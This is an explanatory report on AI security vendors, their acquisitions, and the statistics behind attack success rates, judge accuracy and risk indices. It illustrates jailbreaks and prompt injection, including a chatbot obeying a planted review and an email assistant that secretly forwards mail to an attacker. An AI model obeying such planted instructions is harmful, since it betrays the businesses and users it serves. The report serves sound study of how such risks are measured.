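# How AI security vendors produce risk assessments, and how much weight their evidence can bear

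## What AI security vendors sell and what they publish

AI security vendors sell testing of AI systems, protection for them, or both. Their customers are mostly businesses that have put a chatbot or automated assistant into daily use and worry that somebody will trick it. The vendors also publish many of the figures on how easily such systems can be tricked, including results of test attacks, rankings of AI models, accuracy rates for their own products and counts of real attacks.

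### The basic terms

In this field, "model" usually means a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to answer whatever text it receives. Suppose an online furniture shop puts a support chatbot on its website. The shop rents the model from an AI company and adds its own written instructions, telling it to answer questions about orders and products, be polite, and promise no discounts. The model receives one continuous text containing those instructions, the customer's message and any documents the shop lets it look up, and writes a reply.

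The AI company trained the model to refuse certain requests, such as abusive verse about a named person. The model refuses a customer who asks for the verse outright, but it may write the verse if the customer asks for it as a speech in a school play about bullies. If that works, the customer's message is a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse.

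Prompt injection can happen even when the customer does nothing wrong. For example, the chatbot might read product reviews before it answers questions about a sofa, and a prankster might have posted a review telling any assistant that reads it to promise free returns for ten years. If the chatbot makes that promise, it has followed instructions hidden in the review, against the shop's wishes. Schulhoff's *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit* instead separates the terms by target, using "jailbreaking" for tricking a bare model and "prompt injection" for tricking a model that a developer has set up for some task. By that definition, the school-play trick would also count as prompt injection, so two vendors that report numbers of "prompt injections" may be counting different things.

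If the shop lets its chatbot issue refunds and send email, the chatbot becomes an agent, an AI system that takes actions through tools as well as answering. The planted review could then cost the shop money. Schulhoff describes an email assistant asked to forward the day's operational messages to a chief of staff. One incoming email contains hidden instructions to forward mail to an attacker. The assistant follows them, and may also forward the messages to the chief of staff, so that nothing looks wrong.

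Sources disagree about how much risk a plain chatbot poses. Schulhoff thinks that a bot with no tools and no private data can do no harm that its users could not do elsewhere. Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* reports on a buyers' guide from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security. It lists risks even for plain chatbots, such as false answers that employees trust and confidential data that leaks through conversation histories or loose access controls. But Schulhoff also tells companies to restrict what data a bot can reach, so both accounts attribute much of the danger to what surrounds the model.

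Red teaming means testing a system by attacking it. For example, the shop could hire someone to try the school-play trick and a few hundred others. A guardrail, which some vendors call an AI firewall, is a filter around the model that blocks harmful inputs or outputs. The shop's guardrail might catch the planted review, but it might also block an honest customer who asks about free returns.

### Testing, protection, and the firms that sell both

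Most commercial testing is now automated. A program, usually a language model, writes attack messages, sends them to the customer's system and improves them as it goes. Dreadnode, a testing firm founded in 2023, runs more than 100 known attack strategies, according to CrowdStrike (2026), the large security company that has agreed to buy it. The customer describes in plain language what to test. Dreadnode's software ranks the weaknesses by severity, matches them to public checklists such as OWASP's, and produces a report that the customer can use to decide whether to release the system. Staff can reclassify a finding or change its severity, and the software then recalculates the summary figures, so these partly reflect human judgement.

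Runtime protection works while the system is in use. Its core product is the guardrail, usually a language model trained to classify messages as harmful or harmless. Speed matters as well as accuracy because the guardrail filters live traffic. The network security company Check Point (2025) advertised a delay of under 50 milliseconds for the guardrail of Lakera, a start-up it was buying. Vendors also sell monitoring, which records what agents do, and gateways, which enforce rules on traffic between agents and the models or tools they call.

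Many firms sell both testing and defensive software, and they market the connection between the two. CrowdStrike plans to turn Dreadnode's findings into policy recommendations for its own runtime product. Mindgard (2026), a testing firm, now sends its findings, with suggested guardrail rules, to the defensive software its customers already run. This makes engineering sense, because finding a weakness does little good unless someone fixes it. A customer may also prefer one supplier. When Palo Alto Networks (2025) completed its purchase of Protect AI, it quoted a technology chief at the contractor Leidos, a partner of both companies, who welcomed a "single vendor" for scanning, red teaming and runtime protection.

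Schulhoff sees this link between automated attacks and guardrails as a sales device. In a story Schulhoff calls "somewhat speculative", a vendor runs automated attacks on a company's models, shows the alarmed security chief a list of failures, and then offers a guardrail said to catch nearly all of them. Schulhoff also has a commercial interest, since the post ends with an offer of courses and private red-teaming engagements, and gives no figures for how often sales happen this way. But the products described do exist, and vendors themselves advertise using guardrails to block the failures their tests find.

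### Who has bought whom

Since 2024, larger companies have bought many of the start-ups in both lines. *Securing AI's M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On*, a note the analyst firm Forrester published before November 2025, counted eight purchases in 18 months, worth more than $2.0 billion in total. The prices it lists, five of them approximate, add up to a little over $2.5 billion. According to Forrester, buyers wanted talent and a quick entry, but above all they did not want to be the only big security company with nothing to say about AI.

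The table gives the date each deal was announced. Lazar (2024), in *Cisco Acquires Robust Intelligence for AI Security*, gives the day for the earliest deal, which closed within a month according to Cisco's *Fortifying the Future of Security for AI* (2024). Palo Alto Networks (2025) announced its purchase of Protect AI three months before completing it. SiliconANGLE's *F5 acquires AI security provider CalypsoAI for $180M* (2025) dates the announcement by F5, which manages and secures application traffic, and notes that the price was more than four times what CalypsoAI had raised from investors. CrowdStrike (2025) announced its purchase of Pangea the same month. OpenAI (2026), the developer of ChatGPT, announced its own deal. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike buys Fiddler, Dreadnode for reported $495M* (2026) repeats press reports of the prices CrowdStrike paid. Otto (2026), in *F5 to buy AI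 agent security firm Zenity for about $700 million*, reports the newest deal.

| Announced | Buyer | Company bought | What it sold | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 August 2024 | Cisco | Robust Intelligence | Testing and protection of models | About $500 million, Forrester's estimate |
| 28 April 2025 | Palo Alto Networks | Protect AI | Model scanning, red teaming, runtime protection | $650 million, per Forrester |
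| 11 September 2025 | F5 | CalypsoAI | Red teaming and guardrails | $180 million |
| 16 September 2025 | Check Point | Lakera | Red teaming and guardrails | About $300 million, per Forrester |
| September 2025 | CrowdStrike | Pangea | Detection and response for AI | $260 million, per Forrester |
| 9 March 2026 | OpenAI | Promptfoo | Testing tools, partly open source | Undisclosed |
| 3 November 2026 | CrowdStrike | Dreadnode | Automated testing | About $95 million, per press reports |
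| 3 November 2026 | CrowdStrike | Fiddler AI | Monitoring of agents | About $400 million, per press reports |
| 4 December 2026 | F5 | Zenity | Security for agents | About $700 million, per Otto |

The table leaves out smaller and more distant deals. On 29 May 2026, Palo Alto Networks (2026) completed its purchase of Portkey, which makes a gateway for agents. Anaconda acquired Enkrypt AI, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform* (2026), published on 5 August. In October, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, agreed to buy Opaque Systems, whose technology protects sensitive data while AI systems process it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup* (2026). Some vendors remain independent, including HiddenLayer, which raised $100 million from investors in September 2026 (Arghire, *HiddenLayer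 Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security*, 2026).

Security companies made most of these purchases. When one buys a testing firm, it also takes on the people who measure the danger it sells protection against. OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo is different because OpenAI sells language models, and Promptfoo's tools test applications built on them. OpenAI says over a quarter of the Fortune 500 trust these tools. In its earlier CalypsoAI announcement, F5 quoted the analyst firm Gartner on the need for independence from any single model provider.

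### Four kinds of published evidence

Attack tests are the most common kind of risk assessment. The vendor attacks a model or a customer's system many times and reports how many attempts succeeded, as a percentage or a risk score. According to F5, CalypsoAI's score drew on more than 10,000 new attack prompts a month. Private reports go to the customer's head of security, often called the chief information security officer (CISO), and to the engineers who must fix the faults. Anyone can read the public reports, which are usually about well-known models.

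An index combines several test results into one score, and often a ranking. After acquiring CalypsoAI, F5 introduced a leaderboard of popular AI models with a composite security score, a separate score from 0 to 100 for resistance to attacking agents, and a figure for the cost of running the model relative to its security score. F5 says it built the rankings for CISOs and developers choosing a model, and for governance, risk and compliance staff. Rankings also suit procurement staff, who have to compare suppliers without running their own attacks.

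Vendors publish accuracy figures for their own protection products. Check Point reported that Lakera's guardrail had detection rates above 98 percent and false positives (harmless messages wrongly flagged) below 0.5 percent. The announcement doesn't identify the attacks used for the first figure or the ordinary traffic used for the second, and both figures could change considerably with a different mix. Figures like these appear in purchase comparisons, and an auditor or insurer may see them when a customer lists the guardrail among its safeguards.

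Threat statistics describe events outside the laboratory, and may count attacks that a vendor saw on its customers' networks or answers to a survey. Days before the November 2026 acquisitions, CrowdStrike said that a Chinese hacking group had used AI agents to breach about 140 targets in 11 days. The Vanguard USA ended its report on the acquisitions with that figure. A journalist on deadline can quote such a count but has no access to the records behind it. Insurers have the same difficulty with more money at stake, because they must estimate how often losses occur to price a policy, and a new risk has little claims history.

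### Why buyers depend on sellers

Buyers of AI security products can seldom check for themselves whether the products work. Help Net Security reports that many buyers struggle to tell whether a vendor can test how a real system behaves or only runs a packaged set of jailbreak prompts. Models also vary from one session to the next, so a repeated test may give a different result even when nothing has changed.

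Even a striking demonstration may tell the buyer little. Schulhoff argues that automated tools find working attacks against every current model. If that is right, a vendor would succeed against both a carefully defended chatbot and a neglected one, so the success would not help the buyer tell which it owns. Knowing how much effort the attack took, or how much damage it could do, would help, but those are harder to show in a meeting.

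Buyers also learn little from experience after the purchase, because serious failures are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent suffers one damaging attack every ten years on average with a poor guardrail, and one every twenty with a good one. The chance of a first year without a damaging attack is about 90 percent with the poor guardrail and 95 percent with the good one. A buyer who began with even odds of having the good one should move only to about 1.05 to 1 after such a year. Reaching odds of 3 to 1 would take about 22 such years, far longer than any version of the product will last. An attack may also go unnoticed, as with the email assistant that serves its user and the attacker at once.

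George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the standard economic account of markets in which sellers know more than buyers, uses the example of used cars. Suppose the quality of the cars, *x*, is spread evenly between 0 and 2, and a car is worth *x* to its owner and 1.5*x* to a buyer. Every car should then change hands, because it is worth more to the buyer. But buyers cannot see *x*. At a price *p*, only owners whose cars are worth *p* or less will sell, so the average quality on offer is *p*/2, and the average car is worth 1.5 × *p*/2 = 0.75*p* to a buyer. This is less than *p* at any price, so no car sells.

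AI security has not gone that way. Schulhoff, writing before late January 2026, expected a "market correction" once companies realised that guardrails could not do what sellers claimed, but F5 agreed in December to pay nearly four times as much for Zenity as it had for CalypsoAI. The price is evidence of demand, but only weak evidence that the products work. This market also differs from Akerlof's in two ways. Vendors do not fully know the quality of their own products, because nobody can list the attacks that people will invent next year. Buyers also have some signs of quality to go on. Akerlof noted that guarantees, brand names and licences help keep such markets going. Many of the start-ups' products now have a large security company's name behind them, and certificates partly serve the purpose of a licence.

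Ross Anderson, a Cambridge security engineer, applied the argument to computer security in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). Buyers who cannot tell strong protection from weak have no reason to pay extra for strong protection, so vendors have little reason to build it. Anderson also observed that in countries such as Britain, where banks could leave customers to pay for disputed cash-machine withdrawals, the banks grew careless and fraud rose. A guardrail vendor has much the same incentive to be careless if its contract leaves the customer to bear the losses from a missed attack.

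## How an attack success rate is produced

An attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempted attacks that a judge counts as successful. The judge can be a person, a simple rule or another language model. Testers make several choices before calculating the rate, and some of those choices can change it by tens of percentage points.

### The choices behind the percentage

Testers start with a list of requests that a model should refuse. Many take theirs from HarmBench, a public collection whose test set contains 400. If harmless questions get onto the list, a model that properly answers them will look unsafe. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), all Microsoft employees, reviewed 160 requests that other researchers had written to violate AI companies' usage policies. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Ten concerned political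 activities, for which the original researchers had reported success rates above 80 percent on two OpenAI models. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one of those ten cases, and that seven were borderline and two harmless.

The testers then wrap each request in an attack, as the furniture shop's customer did with the school play. The result depends heavily on who picks the attacks. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI tried 1,500 combinations of known techniques on several leading models. A program picked 1,000 of them at random, and one experienced tester put together the other 500. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) counts the combinations that worked on more than 75 percent of the requests in at least one of five dangerous subject areas. Against the model Grok 4.5, about 6 percent of the random combinations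 and 77 percent of the tester's passed that mark. Against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were about 2 and 46 percent.

Testers next choose the model's settings, such as temperature and reasoning level. Temperature controls how much chance affects the model's choice of words. At 0, the model gives more or less the same answer each time. Reasoning is the work a model does on a request before it replies. Timm and colleagues write that higher reasoning levels generally make a model harder to break, since it has more opportunity to detect that something is wrong. Testers also decide whether to attack the bare model or include the surroundings of a real product, such as the shop's written instructions and its guardrail.

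They must also decide how many tries each request gets. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the probability that at least one of *K* tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. With *p* at 1 percent and *K* at 392, that is 98 percent. Chouldechova and colleagues took the 392 from a published comparison in which researchers gave their own method 392 tries per request and a rival method one, and reported success rates of 89 percent for their method and 31 percent for the rival.

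To see how much persistence alone could do, Chouldechova and colleagues sent the 160 requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, a small older model from Meta, without any attack. They took 50 answers to each request at a high temperature, and the judge counted at least one answer as a success for 83 percent of the requests. The best attack in the original study had scored 88 percent on the same model, with a different judge. Counting persistence is reasonable because a real attacker can also ask again, but a rate for 50 tries isn't comparable to a rate for one, and published reports often leave unclear which one they give.

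The judge then reads the model's answers. Mu (2026) recounts in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* that early studies often counted any answer as a success unless it opened with a stock refusal phrase. Under that rule, a rambling answer could count as a successful attack. Most studies now use language models as judges, which also make mistakes.

In the final step, testers can calculate the rate over requests, individual attacks or whole conversations. Chouldechova and colleagues consider the term "attack success rate" misleading because in most jailbreak studies it is the share of requests for which an attack succeeded, however many attacks that took.

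### Fifty requests to DeepSeek R1

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek drew worldwide attention with R1, a reasoning model reportedly trained for about $6 million. At the end of that month Cisco published a security test of R1 by researchers from the University of Pennsylvania and Robust Intelligence, a testing firm that Cisco had bought in 2024. They drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench's 400 and ran an automatic jailbreaking program on each, with the temperature set to 0. Software detected refusals, and people verified the successes. The assessment cost less than $50. ASR here meant the share of requests for which the program found a working jailbreak, and it found one for all 50.

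Fortune (2025) reported that the model had "failed every single test". Results for the other models were scattered across more outlets. SecurityWeek noted that only DeepSeek had reached a 100 percent attack success rate. Futurism gave 96 percent for Meta's Llama 3.1, which ITPro identified as the 405B version, the largest. Capacity gave 36 percent for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 26 percent for the preview version of OpenAI's o1.

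With 50 requests, each one changes the measured rate by two percentage points, and the result depends partly on which requests happened to be drawn. A 95 percent interval gives the range of underlying rates that fit the result reasonably well. If R1's true rate were *r*, the chance of 50 successes in a row would be *r*^50. That falls to 2.5 percent when *r* is about 0.93, so the interval runs from 93 to 100 percent. The table uses Wilson's method, which gives the same lower limit for R1 and sensible limits for rates near 0 and 100 percent.

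| Model | Successes in 50 | ASR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 50 | 100% | 93% to 100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 48 | 96% | 87% to 99% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18 | 36% | 24% to 50% |
| o1-preview | 13 | 26% | 16% to 40% |

The gap between the upper two models, R1 and Llama, and the lower two, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, is far too wide to be luck. R1 and Llama differ by only two requests. If they were equally easy to break and resisted two of 100 attempts between them, both refusals would come from the same model about half the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview differ by five requests, and the interval for that difference runs from about 8 points in Claude's favour to 28 points in o1-preview's. The test therefore sorts the four models into two groups but cannot rank them within either group.

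This weakens Cisco's suggestion that DeepSeek's cheap training methods "may have compromised its safety mechanisms", because Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on a much larger budget, did about as badly. A commenter under the post offered a simpler explanation, that DeepSeek had put little effort into safety. Deciding between the two explanations would require testing the same model before and after the training steps in question. The post also said that R1 had refused no prompt "from the HarmBench set", but the team had tried only an eighth of the set. R1 might have resisted around two dozen of the 400 prompts and still have produced the same result.

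Running a test at temperature 0 lets other people repeat it and expect similar answers, but it does not make a model follow its safety rules more strictly. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the one-try success rate on two Llama 2 models stayed near 20 percent at all but the highest temperatures. When Cisco described 0 as the most conservative setting, ITPro took this to mean that the models would follow their safety rules as strictly as possible.

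### Fifteen models and two kinds of test

Cisco's report of 27 May 2026, *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), was much larger. It compared 15 closed models, which companies rent out but do not release for download, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Each model received the same 2,006 single-turn prompts (one message and one answer each), for 30,090 in all. The researchers also ran 6,986 multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker can adapt during the conversation. Here the ASR was the share of prompts or attacks that succeeded, so the results are not on the same scale as R1's 100 percent.

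Single-turn rates ran from 2.19 to 64.91 percent and multi-turn rates from 7.89 to 88.30 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rose from 2.74 percent in single-turn tests to 24.68 percent in multi-turn tests. Amy Chang, who leads the Cisco team, told Help Net Security that real adversaries "won't stop at the first refusal" and that single-turn scores describe situations attackers don't use (*Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, 2026). This is a good argument for testing conversations. A buyer who saw only the single-turn figures would have put GPT-5.4 about level with Anthropic's Claude models, which scored between 2.19 and 3.64 percent. In multi-turn tests, the Claude models scored between 11 and 16 percent.

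However, GPT-5.4's rise from 2.74 percent in single-turn tests to 24.68 percent in multi-turn tests may come partly from different requests. All three of Amazon's Nova models had lower rates in the multi-turn tests, and Nova 2 Lite fell from 34.05 percent to 7.89, the lowest multi-turn rate of any model. Extra turns alone should not make a competent attacker less successful, since the attacker could always stop after one message, so the two sets of tests probably differ in what they ask for as well as in length. Conley and Chang list hate speech, profanity and specialised advice among the most successful subjects for single-turn prompts, and murder and attempts to extract a model's hidden instructions among the most successful for multi-turn attacks. Comparisons between models on the same test are more reliable than comparisons between the two tests.

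One such comparison is between Grok 4.1 Fast, an xAI model, with reasoning turned off and on. Turning reasoning on cut the success rate of multi-turn attacks from 88.30 to 43.47 percent, and that of single-turn attacks from 34.15 to 23.98 percent. This fits what Timm and colleagues say about reasoning levels. Infosecurity Magazine's *All Major LLMs Exposed to Multi-Turn Manipulation, Warn Researchers* wrongly reports that reasoning made Grok much more vulnerable, which could lead readers to choose the less secure setting.

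### Attacks that come in clusters

Conley and Chang attach a margin of error to each model's rate, which the DeepSeek post did not do. They use the standard approximation for a proportion:

half-width = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*)

Here *p* is the measured rate and *N* is the number of trials. Amazon's Nova Lite had a single-turn rate of 63.61 percent over 2,006 prompts, which gives a margin of 2.11 percentage points either way, the largest for any single-turn rate in the report. GPT-5.4's rate of 2.74 percent gives a margin of about 0.7 points.

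The formula assumes that trials are independent, which is doubtful in the multi-turn test. The 6,986 attacks took place in 1,456 conversations, about 4.8 per conversation. If a model has begun to comply, the next attack in the same conversation is probably more likely to succeed. A pollster who questions five people in each of 100 households has a similar problem. Members of a household tend to vote alike, so the 500 answers carry less information than answers from 500 strangers.

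If the test was spread evenly over the 15 models, each model faced about 466 attacks in 97 conversations. If all 466 attacks are independent, GPT-5.4's attack success rate has a margin of error of about 3.9 points, which puts it between 21 and 29 percent. If the attacks within a conversation always succeed or fail together, only the 97 conversations count, and the margin grows to about 8.6 points, for a range of 16 to 33 percent.

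The effective number of independent attacks should lie between the number of clusters and the total number of attacks. Statisticians estimate it by dividing the total by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the cluster size and *ρ* is the correlation within a cluster. The report gives no value for *ρ*. If *ρ* is 0.5 and *m* is 4.8, the 466 attacks are equivalent to about 161 independent ones, and the half-width of the confidence interval is 6.7 points.

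The independence assumption can change the conclusion. GPT-5.4's multi-turn rate is 8.5 points above Claude Opus 4.6's 16.20 percent. If the attacks are independent, the margin of error on that difference is about 5 points, so GPT-5.4 is easier to break. If only the conversations are independent, the margin is about 11 points, and the difference could be chance. Grok's drop of 44.83 points is larger than its margin under either assumption, which is about 12 points at most. The gap between GPT-5.4's two rates is also larger than its margin under both.

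Because the attacks are clustered in conversations, the success rate can also depend on whether attacks or conversations are counted. The report does not give the share of conversations in which at least one attack worked. For GPT-5.4, that share would be about 25 percent if attacks within a conversation succeed or fail together, and 1 − 0.7532^4.8, or about 74 percent, if they are independent. Both figures are compatible with the published rate.

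### The limits Cisco states

Conley and Chang acknowledge that their team selected prompts partly for their high success rates, and used deliberately difficult ones for sensitive subjects such as violence and self-harm. They write that high rates in those areas do not show how often such things happen in the world. The selection should matter less for comparisons between models, but if the team kept a prompt because it had broken one company's earlier models, that prompt may be unfair to the company's later ones.

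The researchers also used the success labels already in Cisco's data and did not judge the answers again. They treat the mix of human and automatic labelling, and the level of agreement between labellers, as outside the report's scope. Most combinations of model and subject category contain five attacks, so their success rates can only be multiples of 20 percent, and the researchers advise against reading these rates as precise.

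The tests covered base models, without the instructions, content filters and other controls that a company might put around them. In its summary of the report, Cisco argues that no base model withstands persistent attackers, so protection has to move outside the model, to guardrails and monitoring, and it mentions its own product, AI Defense. That is plausible, but the tests included no such protection, so their figures don't measure how much it would help.

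### How often judges are wrong

Judges make two kinds of mistake, and the effect on the rate depends on how often attacks truly succeed. Chouldechova and colleagues give the formula for the simplest case, with one try per request and constant error rates:

expected ASR = *h* × *α* + *f* × (1 − *α*)

Here *α* is the true success rate, *h* is the share of real successes the judge identifies, and *f* is the share of failures it wrongly counts as successes.

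FAR.AI has published these error rates for its own judge, which runs three automatic checks on each answer and counts a success only if all three agree. Timm and colleagues found that the judge agreed with human labels on 89.0 percent of 600 answers. It wrongly counted only 2.3 percent of failures as successes, but it missed 23.6 percent of real successes. These errors make the gap between weak and strong models look smaller than it is. A model with a true rate of 50 percent would show about 39 percent, while one with a true rate of 2 percent would show 3.8 percent because the judge would count some of its many failures as successes.

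As an illustration, if FAR.AI's error rates applied to Cisco's figures for GPT-5.4, the reported 2.74 percent would correspond to a true rate of about 0.6 percent, and the reported 24.68 percent to about 30 percent. The gap would then be larger than Cisco reported. Other error rates could make it smaller, and Conley and Chang publish no error rates.

Mu ran six widely used judges on the same human-labelled answers. On the first set, 400 answers that included plain refusals, the best judge matched the human label 92.3 percent of the time and wrongly counted 5.8 percent of failures as successes. HarmBench's judge matched 88.3 percent of the time. The second set had 330 answers with no refusals, 73 of them labelled successes by people. On this set, a common judge from the benchmark JailbreakBench matched the human label 85.5 percent of the time, but only 64.7 percent of the answers it flagged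 were real successes. Mu's figures imply that it flagged 85 answers, 30 of them wrongly, and missed 18 real successes. Its attack success rate would have been 26 percent, compared with 22 percent from the human labels. The two rates were close because the mistakes partly cancelled out, which a tester cannot count on.

In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), researchers from the Technical University of Munich and Mila found automatic judges much less reliable. They attacked four open models with HarmBench requests and had people label 6,642 answers that one automatic judge had flagged as harmful. People agreed with the judge in 1,437 cases, about 22 percent, though the paper gives the share as 78 percent, apparently by mistake. The researchers then tested four judges on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, where guessing would score 50 percent. HarmBench's judge scored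 45 percent on one model's answers to unmodified requests and 58 percent on another's.

The same judge thus scored 88 percent in one study and about 50 percent in another. Much of the gap probably comes from which answers each study used. People in the Munich and Montreal study saw only answers that a judge had already flagged, which excluded the easy cases, especially outright refusals. The study's accuracy figures therefore describe hard cases and would be too pessimistic for a whole test. But a published ASR also comes from these hard cases, since every counted success is an answer that some judge flagged.

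Repeated tries make a false alarm more likely. If a judge wrongly flags 2.3 percent of harmless answers, and its errors are independent, then 50 harmless answers to the same request have a 69 percent chance of producing at least one false "success". *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that the attack method with the highest apparent rate in one comparison, which used up to 10,000 tries per request, had the lowest rate after correction for false alarms. The paper recommends collecting several flagged answers to a request before counting it as broken. People can also check the flagged answers, as Cisco's team did with DeepSeek R1, which makes its 100 percent success rate more credible than a fully automatic count would be.

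Using the same judge for every model does not remove the problem, because a judge may interpret one model's style better than another's. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which half of all attacks succeed against each of two models, and the judge is right 80 percent of the time on both. It catches 76 percent of successes and wrongly flags 16 percent of failures on the first model, compared with 90 and 30 percent on the second. The measured ASR is therefore 46 percent for the first model and 60 percent for the second. A vendor could publish that 14-point gap in good faith, or feed it into a weighted score, even though the two models are equally vulnerable to the attacks.

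### Harm and frequency

An ASR measures how often a particular set of attacks gets past a particular model, as scored by a particular judge, not how much harm would follow. The labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted an answer as harmful if the model attempted to comply, even if the instructions would have failed in practice. FAR.AI's stricter standard required specific, usable detail, but its labellers, who were experts in attacking models, had no specialist knowledge of weapons and could not confirm that the details were correct. Neither standard accounts for whether the user could have found the same information with a search engine.

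The attack success rate also doesn't measure how much effort a successful attack took. Timm and colleagues estimate that, with their tools, finding one broadly effective jailbreak by random search cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A buyer could compare such figures with what an attacker stands to gain.

An attack success rate does not measure how often real attackers try, because the testers decide how many attacks to make. Suppose 2 percent of attacks succeed against one shop's chatbot, which faces 5,000 a year, and 25 percent succeed against another's, which faces 20. The first shop suffers 100 successful attacks a year and the second suffers five, although the second chatbot would do far worse in a test. A commenter under Cisco's DeepSeek post asked how many real attacks on language models anyone had recorded, a number that an attack test cannot supply.

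## How test results become an index or a ranking

An attack success rate (ASR) covers one set of attacks, but a company choosing a model must weigh many kinds of failure. Several AI security vendors therefore publish an index. To build one, a vendor sorts failures into categories, decides how serious each category is, puts the results on a common scale and chooses how much each counts towards the total. It also has to replace the attacks from time to time, because developers train their models to resist old ones.

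### A formula in the open

Snyk, which sells tools for finding security flaws in software, has published the formula behind its own index. Hofer, Fischer and Baader (2026), in *How We Evaluate Model Risk*, describe running each model as an agent in four roles: chatbot, coding agent, HR agent and personal assistant. An attacking program tries to reach a particular goal, such as stealing a password, and improves its attempts until it succeeds or uses up its budget. This gives an ASR for each goal. Snyk also rates the impact of each goal from 0 to 9, and combines the two:

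risk = 1000 × min(2.5 × ASR, 1) × impact / 9

With the factor of 2.5, the risk score stops rising once the ASR reaches 40 percent. Hofer and colleagues reason that an attacker who can retry needs only one success, so a rise from 10 to 20 percent matters more than a rise from 90 to 100. A goal with an impact of 9 scores 250 at an ASR of 10 percent, and 1,000 at either 40 or 90 percent. A goal with an impact of 3 cannot score above 334 even if every attack works, about the same as the first goal at an ASR of 13 percent. As Hofer and colleagues acknowledge, a low score can mean that the model resisted the attacks or that the goal was minor.

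Snyk then combines goal scores into category scores, and category scores into a total, by squaring the scores, averaging the squares and taking the square root. This gives high scores more weight than a plain average would. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra scored 228, 217 and 145 for three kinds of bias, which gives 200 by Snyk's method and 197 as a plain average. If Snyk added a fourth kind on which the model scored zero, the category score would drop to 173, even though the model had not changed. Hofer and colleagues warn that widening the test can shift scores like this. They also list margins of error as future work, so a reader cannot tell whether Terra's total of 83 is really better than the 92 of its predecessor, GPT-5.5.

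### Five indices compared

F5 acquired its composite security score, the Comprehensive AI Security Index (CASI), when it bought CalypsoAI. CASI runs from 0 to 100, and higher scores are safer. F5 argues that a plain attack success rate is misleading because it treats breaking a bicycle lock like stealing nuclear launch codes. CASI therefore accounts for the severity of the breach, the complexity of the attack and the computing power that the easiest successful attack needed. F5's second index, the Agentic Resistance Score (ARS), covers multi-step attacks by teams of AI agents. It combines the skill an attacker needs, how long the system holds out and the clues that failed attempts reveal. F5 runs the tests itself and doesn't publish the weights or formula for either index.

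Readers can, however, work out how two other columns in F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026) are calculated. Adding 60 percent of a model's CASI score to 40 percent of its average performance on general benchmarks reproduces all ten "risk-to-performance ratio" values for August 2026, so the figure is a weighted average rather than a ratio. The "cost of security" is the model's price divided by its CASI score, with the score written as a fraction of 1.

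Lakera, now part of Check Point, released its AI Model Risk Index in June 2025. Lakera gives a model a job and a set of instructions, then tries to make it break them, either in conversation or through text planted in a document. It counts a financial support bot that writes a haiku about chemistry as a failure, so the index measures whether a model keeps to its role more than how much harm it does. Scores run from 0, if the model resisted every attempt, to 100, if it failed every time.

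Lakera's launch announcements do not explain how the categories combine, but the totals are consistent with a plain average of five category scores, each given to one decimal place. Such an average always has an even second decimal, and so do the totals of all 14 models Lakera ranked, from Claude Sonnet 4 at 23.86 to Llama 4 Maverick at 91.88. If those digits were random, the chance of all 14 being even would be 1 in 16,384.

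The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, launched RiskRubric in August 2025. *Announcing RiskRubric.ai* (Sima, 2025) describes letter grades from A to F, both overall and for six "pillars": transparency, reliability, security, privacy, safety and reputation. Some of these have little to do with attacks. Transparency covers published data sources and licence terms, and reputation covers the model's history. Each model received more than 1,000 prompts for reliability but only a little over 200 hostile ones. With 200 prompts, a measured attack success rate of 10 percent has a margin of error of about 4 points either way, and dividing the prompts among the pillars would widen it. Sima uses "we" throughout and names no outside testing firm.

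The Cloud Security Alliance released a new scoring method in June 2026. Scores now combine impact, likelihood and attack success rate, and the method also covers agents and the servers that connect them to tools (*RiskRubric Scoring Methodology*, 2026). Its "dynamic risk weighting" would make grades harder to compare if the weights differ between models or change over time.

Cisco's LLM Security Leaderboard has the simplest published rule of the five. Sambamoorthy, Chang and Conley explain that resistance to single-turn attacks and resistance to multi-turn attacks each make up half of the score. Cisco labels scores from 85 to 100 "Excellent", 70 to 84 "Good", 50 to 69 "Fair" and anything lower "Poor". Cisco tests bare models here too, but warns that some cloud providers apply filters that it cannot switch off, so a model's high score may be partly due to its provider's filters.

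| Index | What it tests | Scale | How the parts combine | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASI | Jailbreaks and prompt injection | 0 to 100, higher is safer | Unpublished | F5 |
| ARS | Multi-step attacks by AI agents | 0 to 100, higher is safer | Unpublished | F5 |
| AI Model Risk Index | Whether a model keeps to its role under attack | 0 to 100, higher is riskier | Apparently a plain average of five categories | Lakera |
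| RiskRubric | Six pillars, some unrelated to attacks | A to F | Impact, likelihood and ASR, with "dynamic" weights | Cloud Security Alliance |
| LLM Security Leaderboard | Single-turn and multi-turn attacks | 0 to 100, higher is safer | Half each | Cisco |

### How weights decide the order

Cisco's figures for two models show how much the choice of weights can matter. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did much better than Amazon's Nova 2 Lite against single-turn attacks, and worse against multi-turn ones. If multi-turn attacks have a weight of *w*, the weighted success rates of the two models are equal when

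2.74(1 − *w*) + 24.68*w* = 34.05(1 − *w*) + 7.89*w*

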